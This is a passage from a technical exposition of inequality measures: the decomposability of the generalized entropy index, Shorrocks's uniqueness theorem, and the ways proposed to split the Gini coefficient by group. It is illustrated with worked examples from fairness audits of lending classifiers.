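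A worked example in Jin and colleagues omits the division by the mean. It has two groups of five people with benefits of (3, 2, 3, 2, 4) and (3, 4, 3, 3, 2), and the paper gives a Theil index of 0.0848 for all ten people, 0.0990 for the first group and 0.0680 for the second. The correct values are 0.0294, 0.0353 and 0.0227. Each printed figure is too large by a factor of about the mean benefit of the people it covers, so the paper has calculated the average of b ln(b/μ), which is D at α = 1. The example then combines the group figures using the Theil index's weights of 14/29 and 15/29, although D requires a weight of one half for each group. The wrong weights cause only a small error because the group means, 2.8 and 3, are so close. The correct split of the Theil index is 0.0171 + 0.0117 within groups and 0.0006 between them.

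The proof from averages also covers populations that nobody can list. A bank that audits a lending algorithm has data on a sample of applicants, but it wants to know how the algorithm will treat everyone who might apply. Jin and colleagues therefore define the index for a probability distribution over people, with an integral in place of the sum. The population share becomes the probability that a person belongs to group g, and the group's own index uses the distribution of people given that they belong to it. They prove that the decomposition holds for every α from 0 upwards when benefits are bounded. Their benefit rule also keeps every benefit at 1 or more, so α = 0 causes no trouble. (They write out α = 1 and the general case and leave α = 0 to the reader. The last line of the proof prints the symbol for the original benefits where it means the smoothed ones.)

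The identity thus holds exactly in both the sample and the population, but the numbers in the two can differ. Jin and colleagues also bound the likely difference between the two totals. For α = 2, benefits of 1, 2 and 3, and a sample of 10,000 people, the difference is at most 0.36 with 95% confidence. GE(2) cannot exceed 0.17 with those benefits, so the bound is of no use as a margin of error, although it does prove that the sample value converges to the true one.

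### What the weights add up to

The between-group component contains the sum of the weights, Σ p_g r_g^α. Solving for it gives

sum of weights = 1 + α(α−1) × between-group component

For C1 at α = 2, the weights add up to 1 + 2 × 0.025 = 1.05. When the group means differ, the weights add up to more than 1 if α is above 1 or below 0, and to less than 1 if α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, C1's weights add up to 0.994.

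Jin and colleagues write that the weights sum to 1 only at α = 0 and α = 1. These are the only values at which this holds for every partition, but the weights also sum to 1 at any α when the group means are equal, as they are for C2. Kawakubo and Kakamu (2025), in *Multilevel Decomposition of Generalized Entropy Measures Using Constrained Bayes Estimation*, write the weight more symmetrically as p^(1−α) × s^α, where s = p × r is the group's share of all income, or here of all benefits. The weight is the population share at α = 0, the benefit share at α = 1, and a geometric average of the two in between. At α = 2 it is s²/p, which for C1's group 2 is 0.5²/0.4 = 0.625.

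The chain rule for relative entropy also explains why the weights are proportions at α = 0 and α = 1. Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let q_i be person i's share of all benefits. The Theil index equals Σ q_i ln(q_i/(1/n)), which is the relative entropy between the actual benefit shares and equal shares. By the chain rule, the relative entropy over individuals is the relative entropy over groups plus the average relative entropy within groups, weighted by the group probabilities of the first distribution. In the Theil index the first distribution consists of the benefit shares, so they are the weights. Exchanging the two distributions gives the mean log deviation, in which the weights are population shares. *The Census and the Second Law* (Charman, 2017) proposes allocating the seats of the US House of Representatives to minimize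 relative entropy, with each person's weight of representation in place of income, and notes that this quantity is identical to the Theil index.

When the weights add up to more than 1, the within-group component can exceed the inequality of every group. Suppose α = 2, every group has a GE(2) of 0.2, and the between-group component is 0.025. The weights then sum to 1 + 2 × 0.025 = 1.05, so the within-group component is 1.05 × 0.2 = 0.21. An auditor who wants the typical inequality inside a group can divide the within-group component by the sum of the weights.

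Since the weights of nested groups multiply, an analyst can apply the decomposition again inside each group. Kawakubo and Kakamu do this for household income in Japan, which has 47 prefectures divided into about 1,900 municipalities. National inequality equals the inequality between prefectures, plus a weighted sum of the inequality between municipalities inside each prefecture, plus a weighted sum of the inequality inside each municipality.

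For example, the one deserving member of C1's group 2 has a benefit of 0, and the other three members have benefits of 1, 2 and 2. The group's GE(2) of 0.22 is the sum of 0.1667 between these two subgroups and 0.0533 within them. The three-person subgroup has a mean of 5/3 and a GE(2) of 0.04, and its weight inside the group is 0.75 × (5/3 ÷ 1.25)² = 1.333. Multiplying this by the group's weight of 0.625 gives 0.833, which equals p × r² calculated directly for three people out of ten with a relative mean of 5/3.

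The decomposition is exact for indices computed directly from the data, but it can easily fail for estimated indices. Japanese income data often come only as counts of households in each income bracket, so Kawakubo and Kakamu fit smooth income distributions separately for the country, the prefectures and the municipalities. The resulting indices don't satisfy the identity. Kawakubo and Kakamu therefore fix the national estimate, which uses the most data, and adjust the prefectural estimates so that the decomposition holds. They then adjust the municipal estimates to the prefectural ones in the same way.

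### What the weights mean

Two equal-sized groups with mean benefits of 0.5 and 1.5 have an overall mean of 1. The table shows the weight given to inequality within each group in the total index.

| α | Weight of the group with mean 0.5 | Weight of the group with mean 1.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 1.333 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.612 | 0.966 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
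| 2 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.250 |

At α = 2, the usual setting in fairness software, inequality inside one group counts nine times as much as the same inequality inside another group of equal size if the first group's mean benefit is three times as high. In C1, which has two groups of four people, it counts nearly three times as much in the group with the higher mean (0.625 to 0.225). An auditor may find this troubling, since the group with the lower mean benefit is usually the one that prompted the audit.

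The discount is less harsh than it looks, because the index inside each group is relative to that group's own mean. Suppose the worse-off group consists of people with benefits of 0 and 1 in equal numbers, and the better-off group of people with 1 and 2. The gap between members is 1 in both groups, but it is larger relative to a mean of 0.5 than to a mean of 1.5, so GE(2) is 0.5 in the first group and 0.056 in the second. Multiplied by their weights, each contributes 0.0625. At α = 2 the weight cancels the effect of the group's mean, so a given absolute gap counts the same in either group. At α = 0 a given relative gap counts the same in either group, person for person.

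So the choice of α also determines whether absolute or relative gaps count equally across groups. For benefits from the usual rule, absolute gaps seem more natural. A gap of 1 separates a wrongful refusal from a correct decision, and there is no obvious reason why it should matter more in a group whose members the algorithm refuses more often. Someone who thinks another wrong does more harm in a group that already suffers many will want an α below 2, and any value above 0 still works when some benefits are zero.

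The weights must match the value of α. Komarova examines the use of the Theil index with population shares as weights, and of the mean log deviation with income shares. Suppose there are three people, two in one group with benefits of 0 and 1, and one alone in a second group with a benefit of 1. The Theil index is 0.405 for all three people and 0.693 for the pair. If the pair is weighted by its population share, two thirds, the within-group component is 0.462. This exceeds the total, so the between-group component would have to be −0.057. The correct weight is the pair's share of all benefits, one half, which gives 0.347 within groups and 0.059 between them.

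Komarova's comparisons also include the Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation. In these comparisons, a negative remainder appears only when the analyst subtracts the weighted within-group inequality from the total. Subtracting the inequality of the smoothed distribution never gave a negative number, even with measures that don't decompose. An auditor can therefore avoid this error by calculating the between-group component first and subtracting it from the total to get the within-group component. This calculation needs no weights, but dividing the within-group component among the groups requires them.

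Whether the within-group component equals the inequality that would remain if the differences between group means disappeared depends on how they disappear, because the weights can change. Economists often describe the component this way, as does Komarova's introduction. Suppose we multiply every benefit in C1's group 2 by one factor and every benefit in group 3 by another, so that both groups have a mean of 1. Each group's own inequality stays the same, but its weight changes to its population share. GE(2) falls to 0.4 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 0.1667 = 0.155, which is lower than the within-group component of 0.175.

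If we instead add the same amount to every benefit within a group, the variances inside the groups stay the same and GE(2) falls to exactly 0.175. The weights in the mean log deviation don't depend on the group means, so multiplying every benefit within a group by the same factor leaves exactly the within-group component, while adding the same amount generally does not. The usual description is therefore correct at α = 2 if a bank closes the gap by a uniform shift, and at α = 0 if it does so by a uniform percentage. Lending decisions don't change benefits in either way, because an algorithm can only move a person among the three benefit values.

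## Why the generalized entropy family stands alone

The generalized entropy index is additively decomposable at every α. In 1980 Shorrocks proved that, under a few ordinary conditions, no other inequality measure is. The measure must be anonymous, replication invariant and scale invariant, have continuous derivatives with respect to each person's benefit, and be zero when everyone has the same benefit and positive otherwise.

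Every measure that meets all six conditions is GE(α) times a positive constant, for some α. Conversely, every such multiple meets all six conditions as long as benefits are positive. The constant only sets the unit, so the only substantive choice is α.

Speicher and colleagues cite this theorem as a reason for using the index, but their one-sentence summary omits decomposability. They describe generalized entropy as the only differentiable family of indices that is population- and scale-invariant. They may have taken decomposability for granted, since they mention it just before, but the sentence on its own is false. For example, GE(2) + GE(3) is differentiable and has both invariances, but it is not a multiple of any GE(α).

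The sum GE(2) + GE(3) is not even aggregative. It is 0.1866 for both (71, 71, 179, 179) and (95, 95, 95, 215), and both lists have a mean of 125. If a fifth person with a benefit of 0 joins, it rises to 0.4812 for the first list and 0.4834 for the second. The two groups of four have the same size, mean and inequality, so no formula that uses only those figures can produce both results.

### Why the weights are powers

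Nested groups determine the function f in the within-group weight p × f(r), because a town's weight in the country is its weight in its region times the region's weight in the country. If the town's mean is s times the region's, and the region's mean is r times the country's, then the town's mean is rs times the country's. Population shares multiply in the same way and cancel, which leaves

f(rs) = f(r) × f(s)

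The only continuous positive functions with this property are the powers r^α.

To get from the weights to the measure itself, take any measure I that meets the conditions and let D = μ^α × I, where μ is the mean. Multiplying by μ^α turns the weights into population shares, as it does for the generalized entropy index.

Let L be a value below every benefit in a list and H a value above every benefit. We now replace each person with a group whose members each have either L or H, mixed so that the group's mean is that person's benefit b. For the list (1, 3), with L = 0 and H = 4, the group (0, 0, 0, 4) replaces the first person and (0, 4, 4, 4) replaces the second.

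Write d(m) for the value of D in a population of Ls and Hs with mean m. The enlarged population is of this kind and has mean μ, so its value is d(μ). The group that replaced person i has the value d(b_i). Smoothing the groups gives back the original list, with each person copied several times. The decomposition of the enlarged population is therefore

d(μ) = (average of d(b_i)) + D(original list)

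In the example, with the variance as D, this is 4 = 3 + 1. Writing φ for −d and rearranging gives

D = (average of φ(b_i)) − φ(μ)

So an additively decomposable measure is always an average of some function of the benefits, minus that function's value at the mean. The mixing is exact only when b lies a rational fraction of the way from L to H, and continuity extends the result to the other cases. Fine gives the same form when restating Shorrocks's proof, which derives it by comparing partitions and differentiating.

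The list of conditions omits the transfer principle because the conditions already imply it. D is positive whenever benefits differ, so in those cases the average of φ exceeds φ at the average, which makes φ strictly convex. A transfer from a person with more to a person with less therefore lowers the sum of φ.

The argument uses groups that no auditor would report, and it fails if the equation has to hold only for one partition, such as men and women. An auditor could then define a measure as GE(2) between the sexes plus the average of the Gini coefficients within each sex, which would split exactly by construction. But this measure would violate anonymity, because its value would depend on who belongs to which sex as well as on the benefits.

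### A short proof that only powers and logarithms work

Under scale invariance, dividing every benefit by the mean μ leaves inequality unchanged, and the resulting ratios have a mean of 1. The measure is therefore the average of φ(b_i/μ), minus the constant φ(1). In *How to Gauge Inequality and Fairness* (2024), Tizpaz-Niari, Kosheleva and Kreinovich start from an index of this form and show that φ must be a logarithm, a power, or r ln r. They assume that benefits are positive, that φ is twice differentiable, and that each group's size, mean and index value are enough to compute the overall index. They do not assume that the groups' contributions add up.

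Take n people, at least four, whose benefits have a mean of 1, and add one more person with benefit x. The new mean is (n + x)/(n + 1), so everyone's ratio to the mean changes by the factor

λ = (n + 1)/(n + x)

If someone with a benefit of 6 joins four people with a mean of 1, the new mean is 2 and λ is 0.5. By varying the newcomer's benefit x, one can make λ any positive number below 1 + 1/n.

We partition the enlarged population into the original n people and the newcomer. The newcomer's index is always φ(1), so the total index can depend on the original people only through their number, their mean and the sum of φ(b_i). The total index also contains the sum of φ(λb_i). So if two lists of n benefits have the same mean and the same sum of φ(b_i), they must also have the same sum of φ(λb_i).

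Next, change the n benefits by tiny amounts d_1, …, d_n. The mean stays the same if the d_i add up to zero, and the sum of φ(b_i) stays the same, to first order, if Σ φ′(b_i)d_i = 0. Whenever both hold, Σ φ′(λb_i)d_i must also be zero. In the language of vectors, anything perpendicular to both (1, …, 1) and (φ′(b_1), …, φ′(b_n)) is also perpendicular to (φ′(λb_1), …, φ′(λb_n)). That is possible only if the last vector is a combination of the other two, so for every person

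φ′(λb_i) = A × φ′(b_i) + B

The coefficients might seem to depend on the whole list. But subtracting the equation for one person from the equation for another gives A as a ratio that involves only those two people's benefits and λ. Any two people with different values of φ′ will do, so A cannot depend on anyone's benefit in particular, and B cannot either. Both depend on λ alone:

φ′(λr) = A(λ)φ′(r) + B(λ)

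Differentiating with respect to λ and setting λ = 1 gives, with a = A′(1) and b = B′(1),

r φ″(r) = a φ′(r) + b

Apart from an added constant and a multiple of r, this equation has three kinds of solution. If a = 0, then φ′ is b ln r plus a constant, so φ is a multiple of r ln r. If a = −1, φ is a multiple of ln r. For any other a, φ is a multiple of r^(a+1), so α = a + 1. The added terms do not matter because the ratios b_i/μ average to 1, so these terms add the same amount to the index of every list. Requiring the index to be zero at equality removes that amount, and requiring it to be positive elsewhere fixes the sign. The three cases give the Theil index, the mean log deviation and the rest of the family, respectively.

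Fine obtains a similar differential equation by multiplying every income by a factor t and differentiating at t = 1. (The printed equation has the coefficient c where it needs c − 1, but the solutions listed after it are correct.) Fine mainly compares this result with Anthony Atkinson's 1970 work. Atkinson measured social welfare by adding up a function of each person's income, and required that multiplying all incomes by the same number leave the trade-offs between people unchanged. That condition is φ′(λr) = A(λ)φ′(r), without the term B(λ), and its only solutions are powers and the logarithm. The Theil index, for which A(λ) = 1 and B(λ) = ln λ, cannot come from that approach. Decomposability allows the extra term because it only involves comparing lists with the same mean, where adding a constant to φ′ makes no difference.

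### Dropping additivity

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues present their theorem as an advance on Shorrocks's 1980 paper because it does not require the total to be a linear function of the groups' index values. However, Shorrocks had already removed that requirement in 1984, in his theorem on monotonic transformations of additively decomposable measures. That theorem also does not assume that the measure is differentiable or that it is an average.

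Under scale invariance, the theorem makes every aggregative measure a transformation of some GE(α). Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025), in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, restate the theorem in this form while studying how to measure inequality among people who can hide behind several identities. A scale-invariant measure I is aggregative exactly when F(I) = GE(α) for some α and some continuous, increasing function F with F(0) = 0. If the measure is not replication invariant, F can also depend on the size of the population. (Their wording would let α differ from one distribution to the next, which would make the theorem trivial. A single α has to work for all of them.)

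For the coefficient of variation, F(I) = I²/2 and α = 2. The Atkinson index is also a transformation of members of the family. So if an auditor wants a continuous, subgroup-consistent measure that ignores scale and population size, any such measure will rank distributions the same way as some GE(α).

The 1984 theorem also explains why the proof by Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues does not need additivity. Suppose an index is an average of φ(b_i/μ), shifted so that it is zero at equality, and is also some function G of GE(α). When two populations with the same mean are merged, there is no inequality between them, so both the index and GE(α) of the merged population are averages of the two original values, weighted by population share. G must therefore turn every weighted average of two numbers into the same weighted average of its values at those numbers, and the only continuous functions that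 do this are straight lines. Since the index and GE(α) are both zero at equality, the index is a multiple of GE(α). This argument does not apply to the coefficient of variation because it is the square root of an average.

### Bourguignon's results on weights

Bourguignon proved narrower uniqueness results a year before Shorrocks's first paper. Among scale-invariant measures, the mean log deviation is the only one that decomposes with population shares as weights, and the Theil index is the only one that decomposes with income shares. Both results follow from Shorrocks's theorem, because a group's weight p × r^α equals its population share p for every r only if α = 0 (the mean log deviation), and equals its income share p × r for every r only if α = 1 (the Theil index).

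The sum of the weights varies with the between-group component unless α is 0 or 1. This also implies Bourguignon's result that only these two measures have weights with a constant sum.

Komarova turns the two weighting results into a test that needs only three people. The test holds the third person's share of total income fixed while the other two divide the rest in different ways. For each division, it subtracts the pair's weighted inequality from total inequality. The remainder should be the between-group component, so it must not change with how the pair divides its income. Komarova plots the remainders over a triangle that represents every possible division of income among three people, and a measure passes if the lines of equal remainder are straight and parallel.

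For example, the pair can divide an income of 4 as (2, 2) or (1, 3), while the third person has 6. The pair makes up two thirds of the population and has 0.4 of the income. When the pair's incomes are equal, nothing is subtracted, so the remainder equals total inequality.

| Index | Remainder for (2, 2, 6) | Remainder for (1, 3, 6), population weights | Remainder for (1, 3, 6), income weights |
|---|---|---|---|
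| Mean log deviation | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.183 |
| Theil index | 0.148 | 0.113 | 0.148 |
| GE(2) | 0.160 | 0.107 | 0.140 |

The mean log deviation is additively decomposable only with population weights, the Theil index only with income weights, and GE(2) with neither. GE(2) requires the weight 2/3 × 0.6² = 0.24, which gives a between-group component of 0.190 − 0.24 × 0.125 = 0.160.

### Relaxing replication and scale invariance

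Without replication invariance, a decomposable index can be scaled differently for each population size. For example, dividing the Theil index by ln n, its largest possible value for n people, gives an index that runs from 0 to 1 and still decomposes exactly, with a weight of p × r × ln(n_g)/ln(n) for a group of n_g people. But the list (0, 2) scores 1, while the same list with each entry repeated, (0, 0, 2, 2), scores 0.5, so the index is poorly suited to comparing branches of different sizes.

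Dropping scale invariance has much larger effects. In Fine's restatement, Shorrocks's general form is

I = [1/θ(μ, n)] × Σ [φ(b_i) − φ(μ)]

where φ is any strictly convex function and θ any positive function of the mean and the population size. Every such measure splits exactly. Scale invariance and replication invariance together reduce the choice of two functions to the choice of one number, α, so a reader who doubts scale invariance for benefits has no reason to accept that the family is unique.

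The variance is the best-known member of the larger class. Another is the variance divided by the mean, which weights groups by their benefit shares. For the classifier C1 from the ten-person example, this ratio is 0.4, which splits into 0.5 × 0.55 from group 2, 0.3 × 0.25 from group 3 and 0.05 between groups. Bourguignon's results also need scale invariance, because the variance has the same weights as the mean log deviation, and the variance divided by the mean has the same weights as the Theil index.

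*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes a weaker condition than scale invariance, called unit consistency, under which converting incomes from rupees to dollars may change the values of the measure but not which of two distributions is more unequal. Buhong Zheng developed a class of decomposable measures with this property in 2007. One such measure multiplies GE(α) by a power of the mean, μ^δ. A change of currency then multiplies every value by the same factor, and the weight of a group becomes p × r^(α−δ). In the generalized entropy family, α sets both the sensitivity to high and low benefits and the weights of the groups. Adding δ lets an analyst set the two separately, but the measure then changes with the mean even if everyone's share stays the same.

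An auditor may instead prefer a measure that stays the same when everyone's benefit rises by the same amount. Bosmans and Cowell (2010), in *The class of absolute decomposable inequality measures*, give axioms for the complete class of such measures, using a weak form of decomposability and without assuming that the measures are differentiable. The argument from nested groups shows what the additive ones look like. A group's weight can now depend only on its population share and on the difference between its mean and the overall mean. Differences add where ratios multiply, so the weight is p × e^(κ(μ_g − μ)) for some number κ, and the measure is a positive multiple of

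(1/κ²) × average of [e^(κ(b_i − μ)) − 1]

As κ approaches zero, this becomes half the variance. A negative κ gives more weight to low benefits and, unlike an α of zero or below, keeps the measure finite when some benefits are zero.

Adding 1 to every benefit reversed GE(2)'s ranking of C1 and the classifier whose only mistakes are three wrongful refusals. These measures avoid that problem, though it is only one of the problems with GE(2). Under either benefit rule, C1 scores 0.276 and the other classifier 0.150 with κ = −2, and half the variance is 0.2 for C1 and 0.105 for the other. But the unit of the benefit scale now matters, because doubling every benefit has the same effect on the ranking as doubling κ.

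### Changing what it means to equalize a group

All of these results assume that equalizing a group gives each member the arithmetic mean. Foster and Shneyerov used generalized means and obtained a two-parameter class that includes the generalized entropy family and the variance of logarithms. Their proof does not assume continuity or any other regularity condition.

Raising each benefit to a power q before computing GE(α) gives such measures. The arithmetic mean of the powers is the q-th power of a generalized mean, so the index splits exactly into within-group and between-group parts if the between-group part assigns each member their group's generalized mean. For example, C1's group 2 has benefits of 1, 0, 2 and 2, so its generalized mean with q = 2 is √(9/4) = 1.5. As q approaches zero, the generalized mean approaches the geometric mean, and the index divided by q² approaches half the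 variance of logarithms.

Under the shifted benefit rule, which avoids zeros by using the values 1, 2 and 3, the variance of logarithms for C1 is 0.1257. With population shares as weights, it splits into 0.1166 within groups and 0.0090 between them, apart from rounding. Group 2 now has benefits of 2, 1, 3 and 3, totaling 9. Its geometric mean is 2.06, so giving each member that amount leaves a total of only 8.24. With q = 2 and the original benefits, equalizing the group raises its total from 5 to 6. The between-group component therefore no longer describes a population in which the members of each group have split their total benefit equally.

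Foster and Shneyerov's class can contain the variance of logarithms because they require only a minimal form of the transfer principle, for populations of two. For two people, the variance of logarithms depends only on the ratio of their incomes, so it falls whenever the richer gives to the poorer without reversing their order. In larger populations, such a transfer can raise it. Suppose eight people have incomes of 1 and two others have 20 and 30. If the person with 30 gives 5 to the person with 20, the variance of logarithms rises from 1.645 to 1.658.

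Foster and Shneyerov (2000), in *Path independent inequality measures*, require the within-group component to equal the measure applied to a standardized distribution, in which every group is rescaled to the same representative income. The between-group component is the inequality of a smoothed distribution built from the representative incomes. The mean log deviation meets this requirement with the arithmetic mean as the representative income, and the variance of logarithms meets it with the geometric mean. GE(2) does not, since rescaling C1's groups to a common mean leaves less inequality than the within-group component. An auditor who wants an exact split therefore has fewer measures to choose from if the within-group component must also equal the inequality left after proportional rescaling closes the gaps between groups.

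Finally, the between-group component can be defined by comparing individuals in different groups, without smoothing. *The decomposition of inequality reconsidered* takes this approach and calls the measures that split this way weakly decomposable. Each is proportional to the sum of the inequality between all pairs of people, which splits into a sum over pairs within groups and a sum over pairs across groups. The class includes extensions of the Gini coefficient and of the variance of logarithms. But this between-group component can be positive even when the group means are equal. For example, groups with benefits of (0, 2) and (1, 1) have the same mean, but any two people from different groups have unequal benefits.

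## Inequality measures that fail the property

Shorrocks's theorem rules out additive decomposability for smooth, scale-invariant and replication-invariant measures outside the generalized entropy family. Bourguignon's 1979 paper had already distinguished two kinds of failure. Some measures are aggregative but not additive, and a monotone transformation makes them additively decomposable. Others, including the Gini coefficient, are not even aggregative, so two populations whose groups match in size, mean and inequality can still differ in overall inequality.

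### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient is the sum of the absolute differences between all pairs of people, counting each pair twice, divided by 2n²μ, where n is the number of people and μ is the mean. In the list (2, 6, 10), the differences are 4, 4 and 8, which add up to 16, or 32 with each pair counted twice. Dividing by 2 × 9 × 6 = 108 gives 0.296.

Let group A be (2, 6, 10) and group B be (8, 8). The Gini coefficient of all five people is 0.212. If A changes to (3, 4, 11), its mean is still 6 and its pairwise differences are 1, 7 and 8, which again add up to 16, so its Gini coefficient is still 0.296. The Gini coefficient of all five people rises to 0.235, although B has not changed.

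The total can rise even when inequality falls in one group and stays the same in the other. If A changes to (3, 4.1, 10.9) instead, its Gini coefficient drops to 0.293, but the total still rises, to 0.232. So the Gini coefficient is not subgroup consistent either, as *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* also notes.

This happens because the effect of a transfer on the Gini coefficient depends on how many ranks it crosses. To get from (2, 6, 10) to (3, 4, 11), the middle person gives 1 to the poorest and 1 to the richest. Inside A, each gift crosses one rank, so the first reduces inequality as much as the second increases it. In the whole population, the two members of B stand between the middle person and the richest, so the second gift crosses three ranks and has three times the effect of the first, which still crosses one.

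Someone who accepts Sen and Foster's objection to subgroup consistency will see this as a strength. The lists (1, 13, 13, 13) and (7, 7, 7, 19), which illustrated that objection, both have a Gini coefficient of 0.225. If four outsiders with 13 each join, the Gini coefficient of the combined population is 0.114 with the first list and 0.179 with the second. If the outsiders have 7 each, it is 0.243 with the first list and 0.154 with the second. These differences show that the Gini coefficient cannot be aggregative.

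### The overlap term

Analysts have split the Gini coefficient by group since the 1960s anyway. Attili (2024), in *Uncovering Complexities in Horizontal Inequality*, traces the usual formula to a 1967 paper by Bhattacharya and Mahalanobis. The between-group part is the Gini coefficient of the smoothed distribution. The within-group part is

Σ p_g × s_g × G_g

where p_g is group g's population share, s_g its share of all income or benefits, and G_g its own Gini coefficient. These two parts usually add up to less than the total, and the difference is the overlap term.

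| Group A (B is always 8, 8) | Total | Between | Within | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 10 | 0.212 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| 3, 4, 11 | 0.235 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.071 |
| 3, 4.1, 10.9 | 0.232 | 0.071 | 0.093 | 0.068 |

When A changes from the first list to the second, the between-group and within-group parts stay the same, and the whole increase of 0.024 is in the overlap term.

Group A has the lower mean, but the groups overlap wherever a member of A has more than a member of B. In the first list, the person with 10 has 2 more than each member of B, for a total of 4. In the second, the person with 11 has 3 more than each, for a total of 6. The overlap term is four times this total divided by 2n²μ = 340, so it is 16/340 = 0.047 for the first list and 24/340 = 0.071 for the second. If no member of the poorer group has more than any member of the richer one, the term is zero and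 the Gini coefficient splits exactly into within-group and between-group terms.

Peter Lambert and Richard Aronson drew the term as an area in 1993. They used the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of all income held by the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20%, and so on. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between this curve and the straight line that represents equality. Fleurbaey, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Within-group inequality*, go through the construction in steps:

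1. Start from the line of equality and give everyone their group's mean, with the poorer group first. The line bends, and twice the area it moves through is the between-group part.
2. Put the actual incomes back, but keep the people lined up by group, and by income inside each group. The curve sags further, and twice this area is the within-group part.
3. Line everybody up by income, ignoring groups. The curve drops to the Lorenz curve, and twice this last area is the overlap term.

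In the first list, the running totals are 2, 8, 18, 26 and 34 in group order, and 2, 8, 16, 24 and 34 in income order. They differ by 2 at each of the third and fourth people, so twice the area between the curves is 2 × 4/(5 × 34) = 0.047.

The overlap term can be the largest of the three parts. Suppose a bank has ten branches of equal size, and the benefits in every branch have the same distribution, with a Gini coefficient of 0.4. The total is also 0.4, and there is no inequality between branches. But each branch's weight is 0.1 × 0.1, so the within-group part is only 0.04, and the overlap term is 0.36. Reporting "within groups: 10%" would be misleading, since all of the inequality is inside the branches. With a generalized entropy index, the weights add up to 1 when all groups have the same mean, so the within-group part would equal the total.

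Benefits that take only the values 0, 1 and 2 produce a lot of overlap. Classifier C1 from the ten-person example has a Gini coefficient of 0.32, of which 0.12 is between groups, 0.10 is within them and 0.10 is overlap. C2 has a Gini coefficient of 0.42, of which none is between groups, 0.14 is within them and 0.28 is overlap.

Lambert and Decoster prove in *The Gini Coefficient Reveals More* that, for two groups, a transfer from richer to poorer inside one group reduces the overlap term. Scaling up the incomes of the group with the lower mean increases the term, which is largest when the two means are equal. For example, if we multiply group A's incomes (2, 6, 10) by 4/3, both groups have a mean of 8. The between-group part falls from 0.071 to zero, and the overlap term rises from 0.047 to 0.107. So if a bank raised the benefits of a disadvantaged group, part of its Gini coefficient would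 move from the between-group part to the overlap term, which measures neither the gap between the groups nor the inequality inside them.

### Attempts to interpret or remove the overlap

According to Komarova, Graham Pyatt described the three-part split in 1976, and Dilip Mookherjee and Shorrocks argued in 1982 that the third part is necessary for the parts to add up to the total but hard to interpret in economic terms. Later authors have mostly tried to change the other two parts so that the third shrinks or disappears.

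In 1991, Shlomo Yitzhaki and Robert Lerman weighted each group's Gini coefficient by its income share alone. Their between-group part depends on the group means and on the average rank of each group's members in the whole population. With this version, ten identical branches have a within-group part equal to the total and no remainder. But there can be a remainder even when the groups do not overlap. For the groups (2, 6, 10) and (20, 20), it is −0.037. Attili writes that the remainders of both versions are non-negative and vanish without overlap, but this is true only of the older version.

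Fleurbaey and colleagues address a different problem: the usual within-group part depends on the gap between the groups, because a group's income share rises with its mean. They borrow Foster and Shneyerov's idea of rescaling every group to the same mean before measuring inequality inside groups. Each group's weight is then p_g², which does not depend on the means. If the overlap term stays the same, however, the between-group part has to offset the change, so it varies with inequality inside the groups. They conclude that a study of inequality inside groups should use the rescaled version and a study of gaps between groups should use the usual one. They also propose combining the rescaled within-group part with the usual between-group part, which leaves a new remainder.

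Heikkuri and Schief (2026), in *Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient*, eliminate the remainder. They list axioms for how the within-group and between-group parts should behave and derive the only split of the Gini coefficient that satisfies them. The same framework gives the standard formula when applied to the generalized entropy index, so it generalizes the usual split.

Komarova works out the case of three people, two of whom form a group. If the pair have income shares z₁ and z₂ and the third person has z₃, then

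within = |z₁ − z₂|/3

between = (|z₁ − z₃| + |z₂ − z₃|)/3

Differences inside the pair count as within-group inequality, and differences between the pair and the third person count as between-group inequality. If the pair have incomes of 1 and 3 and the third person has an income of 2, each part is 0.111. The between-group part is positive even though both groups have a mean income of 2.

For larger groups, the split takes more than sorting pairs. The new within-group part is calculated by taking the square root of each term p_g × s_g × G_g in the usual formula, adding the roots, and squaring the sum. For the ten identical branches, each term is 0.004, with a square root of 0.0632. The roots add up to 0.632, and the square of this is 0.4, so all of the inequality is within branches, as it should be.

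The table compares the methods for the groups (2, 6, 10) and (8, 8). The last column gives the remainder after A changes to (3, 4, 11).

| Split | Within | Between | Remainder | Remainder after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual three-part split | 0.094 | 0.071 | 0.047 | 0.071 |
| Yitzhaki and Lerman | 0.157 | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.055 |
| Groups rescaled to one mean | 0.107 | 0.058 | 0.047 | 0.071 |
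| Fleurbaey and colleagues' combination | 0.107 | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.058 |
| Heikkuri and Schief | 0.094 | 0.118 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the change in A raises the between-group part from 0.118 to 0.141, although neither group mean has changed. Heikkuri and Schief give up the property that only differences in group means contribute to this part. Their between-group part is zero when all groups have the same distribution, but equal means are not enough to make it zero. For C2, whose three groups all have a mean benefit of 1, it is 0.021, because benefits are more spread out in group 1 than in the other two. The groups also don't contribute separately to the within-group part, because the squaring makes the effect of one group's inequality depend on how unequal the other groups are.

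Attili deliberately does not base the between-group part on means, because two groups can have the same mean and very different distributions. Attili instead compares people who have the same rank in different groups, the richest with the richest and the poorest with the poorest. For the groups (8, 3) and (6, 2), the differences of 5 and 4 inside the groups count as within-group inequality, and the differences of 2 and 1 between people of the same rank count as between-group inequality. The remaining comparisons, 8 with 2 and 6 with 3, reflect both kinds of inequality.

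Attili divides these by going through an intermediate person. The gap of 6 between 8 and 2, for instance, is 5 from the richest to the poorest member of the first group plus 1 from there to the poorest member of the second. When the steps go in opposite directions, as they do between 6 and 3, Attili scales them down proportionally so that they add up to the gap. The total Gini coefficient of 0.276 then splits into 0.208 within groups and 0.069 between them. Attili acknowledges that the scaling rule is a choice. A different rule would give more weight to large or to small differences.

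All of these methods split the same total. When A changes to (3, 4.1, 10.9), its inequality falls but the total rises, whichever split is used. An auditor therefore cannot use the Gini coefficient to tell branches that reducing inequality among their own applicants will reduce the overall figure. Heikkuri and Schief's split may be useful to an auditor who only wants to describe a fixed set of data, and *GINIDECOMP*, by Heikkuri, Schief and Välimäki, provides a command that calculates it in the statistics program Stata.

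### The Hoover index

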